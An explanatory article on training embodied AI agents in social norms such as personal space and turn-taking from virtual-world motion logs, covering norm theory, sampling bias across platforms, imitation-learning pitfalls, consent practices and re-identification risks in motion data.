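# Teaching embodied agents social norms from human behaviour in virtual worlds

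## What virtual worlds record and what makes behaviour a norm

A virtual world is a shared, computer-generated space in which people meet through avatars, the bodies that represent them there. Some people enter through an ordinary screen, with a keyboard or game controller, and others wear a headset that tracks their head and hands. Virtual worlds that people enter mainly with headsets, such as VRChat, are called social VR. The software must track every avatar's position to draw it, so it can also store those positions. This stored behaviour could be used to teach manners to an embodied agent, an AI system that acts through a body, either a robot or an animated character.

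An animated character that joins three people talking in a virtual room has to work out where to stand, when to speak and what to do with its hands in the meantime. If it stands too close, it crowds someone, and if it stands too far away, nobody can tell whether it has joined. Hands that hang motionless also make an impression. People manage all this without thinking about it, and few could write down how, but a great many have done it in virtual rooms while a computer recorded what they did.

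### What a log holds

Virtual worlds can record a time-stamped log of people's positions, rotations, speech and actions. *A Large-Scale Study of Proxemics and Gaze in Groups* (Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2023) describes such a log from university students who held their weekly class discussions on ENGAGE, a social VR platform. Thirty times a second, the platform stored four points for each person, which were the headset, the two hand controllers and a "root". Each point has three numbers for position and three for rotation, so each sample holds 24 numbers per person, and a session of average length (31 minutes) produces about 1.3 million. The recordings in *Predicting and Understanding Turn-Taking Behavior in Open-Ended Group Activities in Virtual Reality* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), from a later term of the same course, also include sound, both as audio files and as a running volume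 between 0 and 1.

The root marks where the wearer's patch of real floor currently lies in the virtual world. It is needed because a headset measures the head's position only within the wearer's own room. If the wearer takes a step or leans, the headset moves and the root stays put. If the wearer pushes a joystick or teleports (points at a spot and presses a button to appear there), the root moves and carries the head and hands with it. To find out where someone stood in the virtual world, a researcher combines the root with the headset's position.

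Two people may both end up a metre closer to a speaker, one by walking and the other by pressing a button to teleport, and the log records how each of them moved. A robot can step and lean but can't teleport, so anyone who hopes to transfer the behaviour to a robot has to check which kind of movement produced it.

Researchers compute personal space and speaking turns afterwards, because none of the 24 numbers measures personal space and nothing in the log marks when a turn starts. Wang and colleagues measure interpersonal distance as the horizontal distance between two people's heads. They count someone as speaking when the volume rises above 0.1, and they join bursts of speech less than half a second apart so that a pause for breath doesn't count as a change of speaker. These choices are sensible, but different thresholds could give an agent different turns to learn from.

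### What a log leaves out

Three-point tracking records only the headset and two hand controllers, so software has to estimate the rest of the body, including any legs the avatar shows on screen. It usually does this by inverse kinematics, which works out a plausible pose for the joints from the known positions of the head and hands. If the wearer had already turned one foot towards the door, the recording won't show it. These recordings also leave out finger movements.

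Some headsets track eye movements, but the ones that Miller and colleagues handed out did not, so head direction had to stand in for gaze. It is a rough substitute because the headset's field of view is 104 degrees wide, and a student who faces the speaker may be reading a whiteboard off to one side. The log also has no facial expressions, so it misses signals such as a smile inviting a newcomer to come closer.

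The recordings also don't include the wearer's real surroundings. Each student joined from a different private space, and Miller and colleagues list the differences among those spaces as a possible hidden influence on their results. A student who doesn't step back when somebody comes close may be comfortable at that distance, or may have a bed or other obstacle behind them.

The recordings also lack the context needed to interpret distance. Two avatars half a metre apart could be old friends, or one person could be cornering the other, and the coordinates could be identical. Miller and colleagues asked participants whom they already knew. In one of their two terms, 38 participants knew nobody in their discussion group before the course, while others knew one or more members. Personality scores also came from a questionnaire. Intentions are missing too, since a person who raises a hand and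 drops it again might have abandoned an attempt to speak or might have been scratching an itch.

Even audio recordings, which capture the words people say, don't label what those words do in the conversation. For *Conversational Dynamics in Social Virtual Reality*, a study of 109 participants in a virtual classroom, researchers had to develop a scheme of ten speech acts, including questions, opinions and disagreements, and use it to code 9,738 stretches of talk. Existing schemes were not enough, so the researchers added a category for remarks that make sense only to someone who can see the virtual object being discussed.

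### Keyboards and headsets

A log from a screen-based world has different gaps. *Applying the Barker School concept of 'behaviour settings' to virtual contexts* (Aunger, Deterding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes worlds that surround the user's senses from worlds that the user views through a window, as in Second Life on a desktop computer. In the second kind, the user presses a key to make the avatar walk and typically picks a ready-made animation from a menu to make it wave, so the log records commands. A headset also records movements the user didn't decide to send, such as leaning slightly towards a speaker, fidgeting, or turning their head just before they talk.

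A keyboard log is probably of little use for learning gesture, because an animator designed every wave it records. It's more useful for learning personal space, because the user decides where to leave the avatar and can leave it rudely close to someone else. Many headset worlds combine physical movement with controller input. The students on ENGAGE, for example, could move by walking or by using the joystick.

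In either kind of world, the software determines what bodies can do. Aunger and colleagues observe that in a virtual space one can point to the rules, written in the source code, that fix what is physically possible. If a log shows that no avatar ever passes through another, the reason may be courtesy, or it may be code that stops avatars at each other's edges. On ENGAGE avatars could overlap, so keeping clear of others there is evidence about how people behave. An overlap was not necessarily rude, because a careless teleport could drop one person on top of another.

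The largest logs belong to companies. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* reports that the platform records 12 billion hours of human interaction a month, including a three-dimensional record of all avatar movement, facial expressions and billions of chat messages a day. The company lists this data as material for training AI models meant to support games that people share with AI-powered characters. In February 2026 its chief executive, David Baszucki, said that it was already using player data to train such characters, according to GamesRadar's *Roblox brags about its experimental AI tech*. Neither source gives evidence on whether the resulting characters behave politely.

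### Two kinds of norm

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and it influences others because common behaviour looks sensible. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, and it works through the prospect of a sanction, a reaction that penalises a breach. In a virtual world, a sanction might be stepping back from someone, objecting, or muting or reporting them. People mostly do what others approve of, so the two kinds of norm usually coincide and are easy to confuse.

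What people do can differ from what they approve of, as Cialdini and colleagues showed in a hospital parking garage. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in an area without bins and observed 139 returning drivers. When the researchers had cleaned the floor beforehand, 11% of the drivers littered. When they had covered it with rubbish, 41% did. In the small group who walked through the dirty garage and had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, 54% littered, although their society strongly and widely disapproves of it. An agent trained on the behaviour of that group would learn that dropping a handbill is socially approved.

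In the opposite case, a norm requires an act that hardly anyone performs. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people who were starving at the time. The Ik accepted that a hunter must share meat with anyone he meets, and that a man whose neighbours help him mend his roof owes them help in return. To avoid these obligations, they hunted alone and in secret, and mended their roofs at night. A log of their movements would contain almost no sharing but many secretive trips, which make no sense unless the duty to share was real. Although the example rests on one man's fieldwork, the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Apologising after walking into someone is also rare, if only because collisions are rare, but people still expect the apology.

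Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because when people follow them, the prohibited behaviour doesn't occur. Bicchieri's examples are the rules against staring at a passer-by and against touching someone you aren't close to while you talk, which foreigners tend to learn by breaking them. If nobody in a thousand hours of recordings pats a stranger's avatar on the head, it may be forbidden, or it may never have occurred to anyone. Bicchieri thinks you cannot tell which without finding out what people believe and expect.

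Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of these expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. The second belief may include that others are ready to punish violations. If people's preference depends only on the first belief, the rule is a descriptive norm, in a slightly narrower sense than Cialdini's. If it depends on neither, the behaviour is a shared habit, such as wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter, which people would do whatever their neighbours wore. All of these can look the same from the outside. Bicchieri gives the examples of an office with casual Fridays, where everyone dresses alike once a week and nobody minds an exception, and a Los Angeles gang, whose members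 also dress alike but punish exceptions.

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes norms from widespread preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so it is a widespread preference. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and insist on it. The paper's working definition of a norm has five parts: a community, a context, an action, how strongly people demand or forbid the action, and how many comply. A virtual world's log is a very good record of the action and how common it is. With some outside knowledge, researchers can also use it to identify the community and the context, but it contains almost no evidence of how strongly people demand or forbid the action.

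Malle and colleagues also require that people actually comply with a norm for it to count as one, but on Bicchieri's account a norm can exist in a population that isn't currently following it. Her view is safer for an agent that has to behave well, because if norms required compliance, the rule against littering would no longer hold in a garage where enough people littered.

Logs from virtual worlds record what people did but not what they ought to do, which is the central difficulty in learning norms from them. Ten times as many hours of data would give a better estimate of how common an act is, but still wouldn't show whether anyone approves of it. Sanctions are the most promising exception, because the log also records when someone steps back from another person or mutes them.

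### How an agent could learn from a log

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. For the character in the virtual room, the policy's inputs are where the three people are, which way they face and who is talking, and its output is the character's next small movement or its decision to speak. A programmer could write this rule by hand, but imitation learning trains it on recorded human behaviour instead.

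Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from recorded behaviour. It trains an agent to predict what the human did next in each recorded situation. It doesn't represent why people acted as they did, so it treats whatever was common in the recordings as correct, and an agent trained on the drivers in the dirty garage would learn to litter.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which preferences would explain the recorded behaviour. The agent then acts on those preferences, which may help in situations that the recordings never covered. If people keep giving up a better view of a shared object to stay out of each other's way, the method can infer that they care about space, but not why they care. Malle and colleagues call learning by observation alone "misleading" and point out that even sophisticated versions of inverse reinforcement learning fail to separate personal preferences from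 the norms of a community. Some methods try to separate them by checking how many people show a pattern. That will rule out one person's quirk, but it seems bound to mistake a common preference, such as taking milk in coffee, for a norm.

Recordings of people interacting with each other also can't show how people want a machine to behave. Aunger and colleagues warn that participants in a virtual setting may not share the same norms, or may not apply them to one another, especially when some of the participants are AI systems. Three people in a room have a sense of how a fourth person should join them, but they may want a machine to act differently, perhaps by waiting longer or not touching anything.

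## Choosing whose behaviour to learn from

A norm holds within a particular population, so an agent could copy one group accurately and still seem rude to another. Whoever trains an agent on a virtual world's log therefore also chooses which people it will resemble. Users' ages, cultures, devices and habits differ between virtual worlds. Roblox has many children, VRChat has a large Japanese following, and the most carefully measured recordings come from university students in a class.

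### The platforms in late 2026

VRChat reported a daily average of 100,000 people online at once and a record of 158,192, according to Road to VR's *‘VRChat’ Reveals Key Stats, Claiming Significant Growth in Japanese Usership*. The record came during a Japanese-language concert in February 2026. People can enter from a headset, a computer or a phone, so even a VRChat log includes some people whose hands no device was tracking.

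Horizon Worlds, Meta's social platform, has moved away from headsets. On 17 March Meta told users that its Quest headsets would stop supporting the platform on 15 June, but it reversed the decision within about a day, according to Euronews' *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said headset support would continue "for existing games", as UploadVR's *Meta Backtracks, Will Keep Horizon Worlds VR Support "For Existing Games"* reported. Worlds built on Meta's newer software would still lose it. In September Meta said that most of Worlds would move to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing mobile games. By November Meta had removed the Worlds feed from the Horizon phone app for some users, which left Worlds near the bottom of the general search results, according to Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds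 From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*. Horizon logs from 2024 and 2027 would therefore record different activities under the same name, and the later logs would mostly contain touchscreen input from phones.

Rec Room, a social gaming platform, announced that it would close on 1 June 2026 because it had never become sustainably profitable. It offered creators their rooms' data so that they could recreate the rooms elsewhere. A researcher could rebuild a room from this data, but the players who established its customs would no longer be there.

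Roblox is by far the largest potential source. Its users mostly play games on phones, computers and consoles. Second Life, which Linden Lab opened in 2003, is the oldest of these worlds, and people use it to socialise, build and trade. They control their avatars with a keyboard, so agents can learn little about gesture from their logs.

### Who joins

The fullest figures on VRChat's users come from surveys by Virtual Girl Nem, a Japanese performer who appears as an animated avatar, and Liudmila Bredikhina, a Swiss anthropologist. VIVERSE's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2024 Metaverse Identity Survey* summarises 1,012 responses, of which 73.3% came from Japan, 14.1% from North America and 6% from Europe. Nearly half of the respondents who used VRChat were under 30. The survey ran from 24 June to 12 July 2024, and the researchers sought only headset users who had used social VR at least five times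 in the past year, according to VIVERSE's *Share your thoughts in the Social VR Lifestyle Survey “Identity in Metaverse”*. That excludes people who visit VRChat only on a phone or an ordinary screen.

The survey doesn't show that three quarters of VRChat's users are Japanese, because people chose whether to answer and a Japanese celebrity's survey will reach more people in Japan. Road to VR cites an estimate that Japan accounts for 25% of VRChat's mobile downloads, which suggests a smaller share. But mobile downloads don't measure the number of headset users, so neither figure establishes the Japanese share. The company says its Japanese user base has grown 3.9-fold, but doesn't say since when or from what number.

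Gender differences in who uses headsets can also skew the logs, whichever platform researchers choose. UploadVR's *1 In 4 US Teens Say They Play Games On A VR Headset* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,453 American teenagers, in which 32% of boys and 15% of girls said they played games on a VR headset. If these boys and girls were equally likely to use social VR, its American teenage users would include about two boys for every girl. The figures include solitary games, so the ratio on a social platform could be quite different.

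The closest evidence on Horizon Worlds users describes Quest owners, many of whom may never have opened the app. Meta's *Know Your Players* draws on a 2025 survey of about 8,000 people in the United States, half of them active Quest users, and sorts them into four types of gamer. Rec Room's closing announcement reports more than 150 million players over a decade but doesn't break them down by age, gender or country.

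Roblox has the clearest age figure. Just under 40% of its users are 13 or younger, according to *安心・安全なメタバースの実現に関する研究会 報告書 2025* (2025), a report by the Japanese communications ministry's expert panel on safe virtual worlds. The same report puts Roblox's daily users in the Asia-Pacific region at 26.3 million in early 2025, up from 18.8 million a year earlier. Recording children raises the question of whether they can consent. In addition, an agent that learned personal space from a log of Roblox behaviour would learn much of it from children playing games such as tag, where running straight at a stranger may be acceptable.

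The student groups on ENGAGE have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their members came because they were taking a course, so the recordings include people who would never have bought a headset. But the recordings are of class discussions, so they are probably useful for teaching an agent how to join a seminar but of little use for teaching it how to join a party.

In the 2024 survey, 50% of respondents used "semi-human" avatars, 38% used human ones, and over 60% chose an avatar that looked nothing like them. About 70% of the men and 74% of the women used feminine avatars. Anime News Network (2022) reported a similar pattern from an earlier survey of 876 people, most of them in Japan. In such a population, an avatar's appearance is almost no guide to its user's gender. On the 2024 figures, a feminine avatar multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by 74/70, or about 1.06. If a developer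 labelled a log by the look of the avatars and used it to train "male" and "female" manners, the labels would mainly reflect users' taste in avatars.

### Who stays

People who stay longer leave more data. Rec Room says its players spent a combined 68,000 years on the platform, an average of about four hours for each of 150 million people. Nem and Bredikhina's 2021 survey received 1,197 responses, and almost half of the respondents had spent more than 500 hours in social VR, according to grape Japan. One person who spends 500 hours takes up as much of a log as 125 people who spend four hours each.

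If a platform has 90 visitors who stay for four hours each and 10 regulars who stay for 500 hours each, the regulars are a tenth of the people but produce 5,000 of the 5,360 recorded hours, or 93%. A program that picks training examples at random from those hours will learn almost entirely from the regulars.

One argument for letting regulars dominate the training data is that they know the local customs and can work the controls, while a newcomer may bump into people by accident. Newcomers can also be numerous. JP Shoshinsha Plaza, a VRChat world where Japanese speakers learn the basics, passed two million visits on 3 December 2026, about seven months after its first million, according to Watagee News' *VRChat「JP初心者プラザ」来場200万人突破！* (2026). Those totals include repeat visits. A log from such a world would contain plenty of mistakes, and perhaps also regulars correcting them.

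But regulars are also the people whom the customs didn't drive away. About 75% of respondents to the 2021 survey said they kept less distance in VR than in physical life. Perhaps headsets make closeness comfortable, or perhaps people who dislike being crowded leave after an evening and contribute an hour of data, while those who enjoy it contribute hundreds. Either would produce the same log. The difference matters for an agent in a hospital or a shop, which will meet the people who would have left. This problem affects the student recordings less, because the students had a reason to come back each week whether or not they liked the company.

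### What the software permits

Two platforms with identical users could still produce different logs, because they give people different tools for protecting themselves. *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of VRChat and Horizon Worlds. It describes personal boundary bubbles, which keep other avatars away from a user, as well as blocking, reporting and voting to remove someone. Horizon Worlds also automatically suppresses the audio of people who are disruptive or use foul language.

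A personal-space bubble keeps people apart whether or not they are courteous, and it may make them less careful. Someone who knows the software will stop them at the edge of another person's bubble can walk straight towards that person without harm. An agent that learned to do this would walk into people in a physical room or a virtual world without bubbles.

The other tools also distort the record. If software mutes a speaker, the log may show a person talking while everyone else ignores them, which looks like rudeness or a pause that nobody wanted to fill. Blocking on VRChat hides two users from each other, so one may stand on top of the other without either knowing. A developer can correct for these distortions only if the log also records which settings each user had on at the time.

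### Customs within one platform

VRChat has more than 250,000 communities, and its users build the rooms and run most of the events, so the platform hardly has a single set of manners. Many users, known as "mutes", take part without speaking. In a room where several regulars are mutes, a nod or a wave can replace a spoken turn, and people who look towards a silent avatar may be waiting for its answer. An agent trained on rooms where everyone talks would probably interrupt these silent turns.

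Customs also change as the population does. Kunitake Yuto, who heads the Japanese non-profit organisation Virtual Rights, gave the Japanese ministry's panel an example. Early users who bought avatars and accessories from one another had an unspoken understanding that a buyer was the creator's fan and would usually overlook a product that didn't work as described. Newer users with different backgrounds don't share that understanding, so the disputes come into the open. This custom concerns trade, and the panel offers no similar history for personal space, but the arrival of new users could affect other habits too. Japanese search interest in VRChat rose to about five times its 2023 level after a popular streamer posted videos of it in the summer of 2024. Logs recorded before that summer may therefore reflect manners that the newcomers never learned.

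The evidence on Japanese and Western users concerns how people present themselves more than how they move. In the 2024 survey, residents of North America and Europe were more inclined to base their avatars on their physical selves, while residents of Asia were more inclined to use avatars to escape them. *Gender expression and gender identity in virtual reality*, a study based on observation and interviews in VRChat, found that cultural background plays a significant role in how people express and perceive gender. Neither result covers how far apart Japanese speakers and English speakers stand, or how long they wait before replying. One could reasonably expect some difference, but a developer would have to measure it.

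The effect of culture on behaviour is hard to isolate by comparing two platforms. After VRChat, the 2024 respondents in Japan most often used Cluster, a Japanese platform, while those elsewhere most often used Resonite. If people stood closer together on one than on the other, the cause could be the software or the users' nationality. Comparing Japanese-language and English-language rooms inside VRChat holds the software constant. However, VIVERSE attributes the large number of young VRChat users to a surge of teenagers from North America and Europe, so age could still explain a difference. A fair test of culture's effect would also match people by age, device, experience and activity.

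### Why an average can suit nobody

Suppose that people in group A like to stand 1.0 metre from a stranger and people in group B like 1.8 metres, and that a log holds equal hours from each. (The numbers are invented.) Behaviour cloning often trains a policy to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and what the human did. If the policy can't tell the groups apart, it must choose a single distance d for everyone, and its average error is:

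0.5 × (d − 1.0)² + 0.5 × (d − 1.8)²

The average squared error is smallest at d = 1.4, where it equals 0.16. Choosing 1.0 or 1.8 would double it to 0.32. So the agent stands at 1.4 metres, which seems standoffish to everyone in group A and is 40 centimetres too close for everyone in group B. If everyone stays within 20 centimetres of their preferred distance, the log contains no example of anyone standing at 1.4 metres.

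If group A are the regulars, with 90% of the hours, the best single distance falls to 1.08 metres, which is nearly perfect for group A but 72 centimetres too close for group B. The average error also falls, from 0.16 to about 0.06, so a developer who watched only that score would think the agent was improving even though it treated group B worse.

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Some models learn the whole range of recorded behaviour and pick from it at random. With equal groups, this agent would stand at 1.0 metre half the time and at 1.8 metres the other half. Its distances would match the log overall, but it would have an even chance of standing 80 centimetres too close to or too far from each person it met.

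### Reweighting, separate policies and context

Reweighting makes some recorded hours count for more than others during training. Each group's weight is its share of the people the agent will meet, divided by its share of the log. If the log is 90% group A and 10% group B, and the agent will meet equal numbers of both, group A's hours get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and group B's get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The best single distance then moves from 1.08 metres back to 1.4. Reweighting stops the regulars from dominating the result, but the agent still learns a single distance for both groups.

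Weighting also reduces precision, because a few people's habits now count for a lot. By a standard formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, 1,000 hours weighted this way give about as much precision as 360 evenly weighted hours. Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the log. To set the weights, a developer needs to know which group each recorded person belongs to and how common each group is where the agent will work, but doesn't need to know anything about the individual the agent is facing. To stop heavy users from dominating, a developer needs only an anonymous account number for each person, so that everyone can be given the same total weight, however long they stayed.

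Training a separate policy for each group gets both distances right, at 1.0 and 1.8 metres, but the agent has to know a person's group when it meets them. If it guesses wrong, its distance is off by 80 centimetres, twice the error of the 1.4-metre compromise. Measured by squared error, separate policies beat the compromise only if the agent identifies the group correctly more than three times in four. If the groups are men and women on VRChat, an avatar's appearance won't identify them that reliably. Spoken language is easier to detect, but assuming that people share the typical preference of those who speak their language is stereotyping, and it will be wrong for many of them.

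Separate policies also divide the data. In the lopsided log, group B's policy would have only 100 of the 1,000 hours to learn from. The two policies also conflict when people from both groups join the same conversation. Recordings of each group on its own don't show what distance people settle on in mixed conversations, so the developer would need recordings of those too.

Conditioning on context keeps one policy but gives it more inputs, such as the language being spoken, the activity, the kind of room and the distances other people are keeping. In a room where 90% of people usually belong to group A, the best prediction is 1.08 metres, and where 90% belong to group B it is 1.72 metres. People don't have to declare which group they belong to. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm includes a community and a context, and these inputs roughly indicate both.

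An agent can learn more from watching the people in a room than from knowing which room it is. Suppose that preferred talking distances follow a bell curve in each group, averaging 1.0 metre in group A and 1.8 metres in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in both. An agent that considers the two groups equally likely would predict a preferred distance of 1.4 metres. If it then sees two people talking at 1.7 metres, which is about 4.5 times as likely in group B as in group A, its best prediction rises to about 1.65 metres. This calculation assumes that the pair chose their distance freely and that the person the agent is about to join shares their custom. If that person then steps back, the agent has better evidence of their preference than any group label could provide.

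The policy can learn to use context only if the log contains enough variety. If every Japanese-language room in the log is small, the policy may learn to stand close whenever it hears Japanese, even though people stood close because the rooms were small. To separate the effects of language and room size, the developer needs recordings of small and large rooms in both languages. The developer also needs to consider which inputs will still be available after training. A robot in a hospital corridor has no room name or platform setting, but it can hear which language people are speaking and see how far apart they stand.

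## Getting consent and protecting the people recorded

To reweight a log or add context to it, a developer has to know something about the people in it, such as their ages, their languages and how often they come back. These details make the log more useful for teaching manners, but they also expose the people in it, most of whom only came to play a game or pass a course. To get consent, a researcher can ask each person beforehand, a platform can offer a setting, or a company can rely on the terms users accept when they sign up.

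### Asking each person first

The student recordings from ENGAGE followed the most careful procedure. The students were taking courses about VR at Stanford, and all of them took part in the headset discussions whether or not they joined the research. An institutional review board (a committee that vets research on people) and a student oversight committee, both at Stanford, approved the study. Miller and colleagues report that students discussed the procedures and data collection for an hour before deciding whether to sign a consent form. A third-party arbiter oversaw the data collection. Students also saw a notice whenever a recording began or they joined one in progress.

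Students aren't really free to refuse if they suspect that refusing will annoy whoever marks their coursework. Researchers and course staff therefore did not learn who had agreed until the course was over, so instructors couldn't hold a refusal against anyone. The drawback is that students who refused were recorded too, because staff couldn't leave them out without finding out who they were. The researchers used only the data of those who had agreed.

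In one course 93 of 101 students agreed, and in the other 158 of 171 did, about 92% both times. That rate is encouraging, but these students had chosen a course about VR, their own university was asking, and they would have been recorded even if they refused. Fewer people would probably agree if a company asked strangers in a public world.

### A setting that users can switch off

Medal, a service for recording and sharing short clips of video games, has more than 17 million monthly users. Its sister company, General Intuition, trains AI agents on those clips. Most of the clips probably have little to do with manners, so this example is only indirect evidence about teaching norms. But it shows how a company can get permission to train on recorded play at a very large scale.

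Medal records the player's actions as well as the video. Its app turns each button press into a game action such as "jump" and discards the original key data. It ignores input that looks like typing and stops recording when the player switches to another program. These precautions protect passwords and private messages, but they don't hide how the player chose to act, since the agents learn from those choices. According to Medal's account of the partnership, the training data consists of clips, controller overlays, actions ("player moved forward") and events ("goal was scored").

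While the "AI Research and Development" setting is on, Medal may use a person's uploaded clips and their metadata to research and develop automated systems, according to Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*. The company doesn't state outright whether the setting starts on, but it very probably does, because the instructions explain only how to turn it off and the choice is presented as opting out.

The default matters because many people never open a settings menu. In August 2026 the streaming site Twitch added a setting that lets streamers stop Amazon from training generative AI on their streams, clips and chat. Amazon may train on their content unless they find and use the setting. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said that nobody would opt in if the company asked, according to The Next Web's *Twitch will train Amazon's AI on your streams* (2026). The Stanford students opted in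 at a rate of 92% after an hour's explanation. They were agreeing to something different, but their response suggests that the purpose and the way of asking affect how many people say yes.

Companies also have a strong financial reason to prefer the default that yields more data. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in 2024 because it wanted the clips for training (The Next Web, *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*). In June 2026 General Intuition announced a $320 million round, closed in January, at a valuation of $2.3 billion (GamesBeat, *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*). By late September it had raised another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, for a total of more than $650 million (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*).

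General Intuition also runs Nerve, a platform that pays people to play games and to operate robots remotely. People who sign up know that their job is to produce data, which removes most of the doubt about consent. But knowing this may make them behave more politely than usual, so the recordings could be less useful for learning everyday manners.

### Terms that everyone accepts

The large virtual worlds mostly get consent through documents that users accept when they join. Users of a headset world must agree to share their motion data, because the world cannot work without sending each person's movements to everyone else in the room. The documents differ in how clearly they separate this from agreeing that the company may keep the movements and train a character on them.

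In November 2023, a VRChat employee explained that the company uses movement data to move a person's avatar and eye-tracking data to animate its eyes, and that it discards voice after passing it on to other users. The employee added that the formal terms and privacy policy take precedence over this explanation. According to VRChat Wiki's *Legal & Guidelines*, the privacy policy now dates from November 2024 and the terms of service from February 2026. The 2023 explanation therefore helps explain why the platform handles motion data, but developers couldn't treat it as permission to train on that data, and users couldn't rely on it as a promise that nobody will.

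Meta gives much more detail. For tracking without controllers, the headset's cameras photograph the wearer's hands and body, and its software fits a generic model to the images. Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2025) states that the headset deletes the images immediately. For users outside Illinois and Texas, Meta stores the estimated poses and body proportions on its servers to diagnose and fix tracking problems. It unlinks them from the user's account after 45 days and may keep them for up to a year. That stated purpose doesn't include teaching social norms to an agent. However, an app from another company receives the same pose data and handles it under its own privacy policy, within limits that Meta sets for developers. Users may therefore have to read two policies to learn how their movement data is handled.

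Roblox (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects the physical movements of people who join in VR, uses them only to provide the experience, and doesn't store them. But it has told shareholders that its training data includes all avatar movement, and a headset user's avatar copies the movements of that person's head and hands. Both statements can be true only if the training data leaves out headset users, or records where their avatars go but not how their heads and hands move. In either case, the stored data would be of little use for learning gesture.

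Roblox's chief executive has said that the company captures the interaction data it uses for training in a "privacy-compliant way", according to the financial site Fintool. The privacy policy lists improving the service and researching "relevant technologies" among its general purposes, and the company presumably relies on wording like this. A player who reads the policy would have trouble guessing that an AI character might one day copy the player's way of approaching strangers. Creators, who build games on the platform, get more specific guidance from Roblox's *AI data sharing* (2026), which explains how they can change their preferences about data for generative AI.

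The three approaches differ most in what happens to someone who does nothing. A Stanford student who never signed the form was left out of the research data. A Medal user who never opens the settings, or a Roblox player who never reads the policy, is very probably in the training data.

### Why removing names doesn't make motion anonymous

Consent still matters if a company deletes the names, because the way a person moves can identify them. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) showed this with players of *Beat Saber*, a headset game in which people slice blocks in time to music.

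The recordings came from BeatLeader, an add-on that posts players' scores to a public leaderboard along with a replay of each performance. The dataset held about 2.7 million replays from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. Each replay records the position and rotation of the player's head and hands, usually 60 to 144 times a second, and the blocks the player was responding to. The researchers trained a program on five minutes of motion per player and tested it on sessions left out of the training data, so that it couldn't succeed just by matching where a player had stood on a particular day.

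The program picked the right player out of a pool of 55,541 players 94.33% of the time when given 100 seconds of new motion, and 73.20% of the time when given 10 seconds. Nair and colleagues also found that fixed traits such as height are enough to tell people apart in groups of up to about 500, but that in a pool this large the program needed differences in how people move.

This result doesn't transfer directly to a log of conversations. *Beat Saber* players respond to the same kinds of blocks, which makes them easy to compare, whereas people in a discussion are all doing different things. The program can also recognise only people whose motion it has already seen under some label, so an attacker would need a second, named recording of the same person. Still, it would be unwise to assume that conversation hides a person's identity. Nair and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study that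 identified people among 511 participants with 95% accuracy, from five minutes of motion recorded while they watched 360-degree videos. The Stanford recordings hold far more than that per person, since students attended up to eight sessions.

Thousands of ordinary measurements in a row can add up to an unusual pattern, and the *Beat Saber* program worked from sequences of movement. Meta describes its estimates of hand size, body scale and pose as "not unique to you", since many people would have the same estimated hand size, but this is a fair point only about single numbers.

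### What a developer can blur

Rescaling everyone to the same height and arm length is one defence. It would remove the traits that identify people in a small group, but the results from the larger pool suggest that plenty of other identifying information would remain.

Adding random errors to the recorded positions offers limited protection against identification. If software shifts each position by about 10 centimetres at random along the line between two people, the two errors combine to put the measured distance off by about 14 centimetres. If the software draws new errors 30 times a second, a learner can average them out, reducing the error to about 2.6 centimetres after one second of standing still. Anyone trying to identify the person can do the same. If the software instead keeps the same shift for the whole session, the distances stay wrong, which makes the data less useful for learning,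 while the shape of every movement is unchanged, so the person may still be identifiable.

It is safer to store only the data needed to teach each norm. For personal space, a developer could record the distance between each pair of heads and the direction each head faces, a few times a second, and discard the hand data. Turn-taking requires the times at which people start and stop talking, and perhaps some head movement. Gestures are harder because teaching them requires the detailed hand motion that makes people recognisable. Software could redraw each gesture in another person's style, but nobody can say in advance which parts of a wave are personal style and which are custom.

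Restricting access to the data can help protect people when blurring it doesn't. Nair and colleagues did not publish their full raw dataset, even though other BeatLeader users could already view the replays. Instead, they offered qualified researchers a de-identified portion large enough to check the results. A company could likewise keep its log private and release only the trained agent.

### What the law requires

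The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly, by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. After the *Beat Saber* result, a company would struggle to argue that a detailed log of head and hand movements falls outside that definition just because it contains no names. VRChat's *U.S. State Data Privacy Laws Disclosure* (2024) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes information "reasonably capable of being associated with" a particular consumer or household.

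Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. Roblox, for example, relies on its contract with the user to process body movement in VR, but says it will ask for consent before training on the voice recordings of users in the European Economic Area. Consent has to be specific and freely given, and the GDPR's preamble rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count. A company that used such a setting in Europe would need another legal basis, most likely its "legitimate interests", which have to outweigh the user's.

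The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, which could cover a person's way of moving. The regulation's strictest rules apply when someone processes such data to identify a person. They probably don't apply to a developer who uses a movement log to learn how far apart people stand, but they do apply to anyone who uses the same log to identify people.

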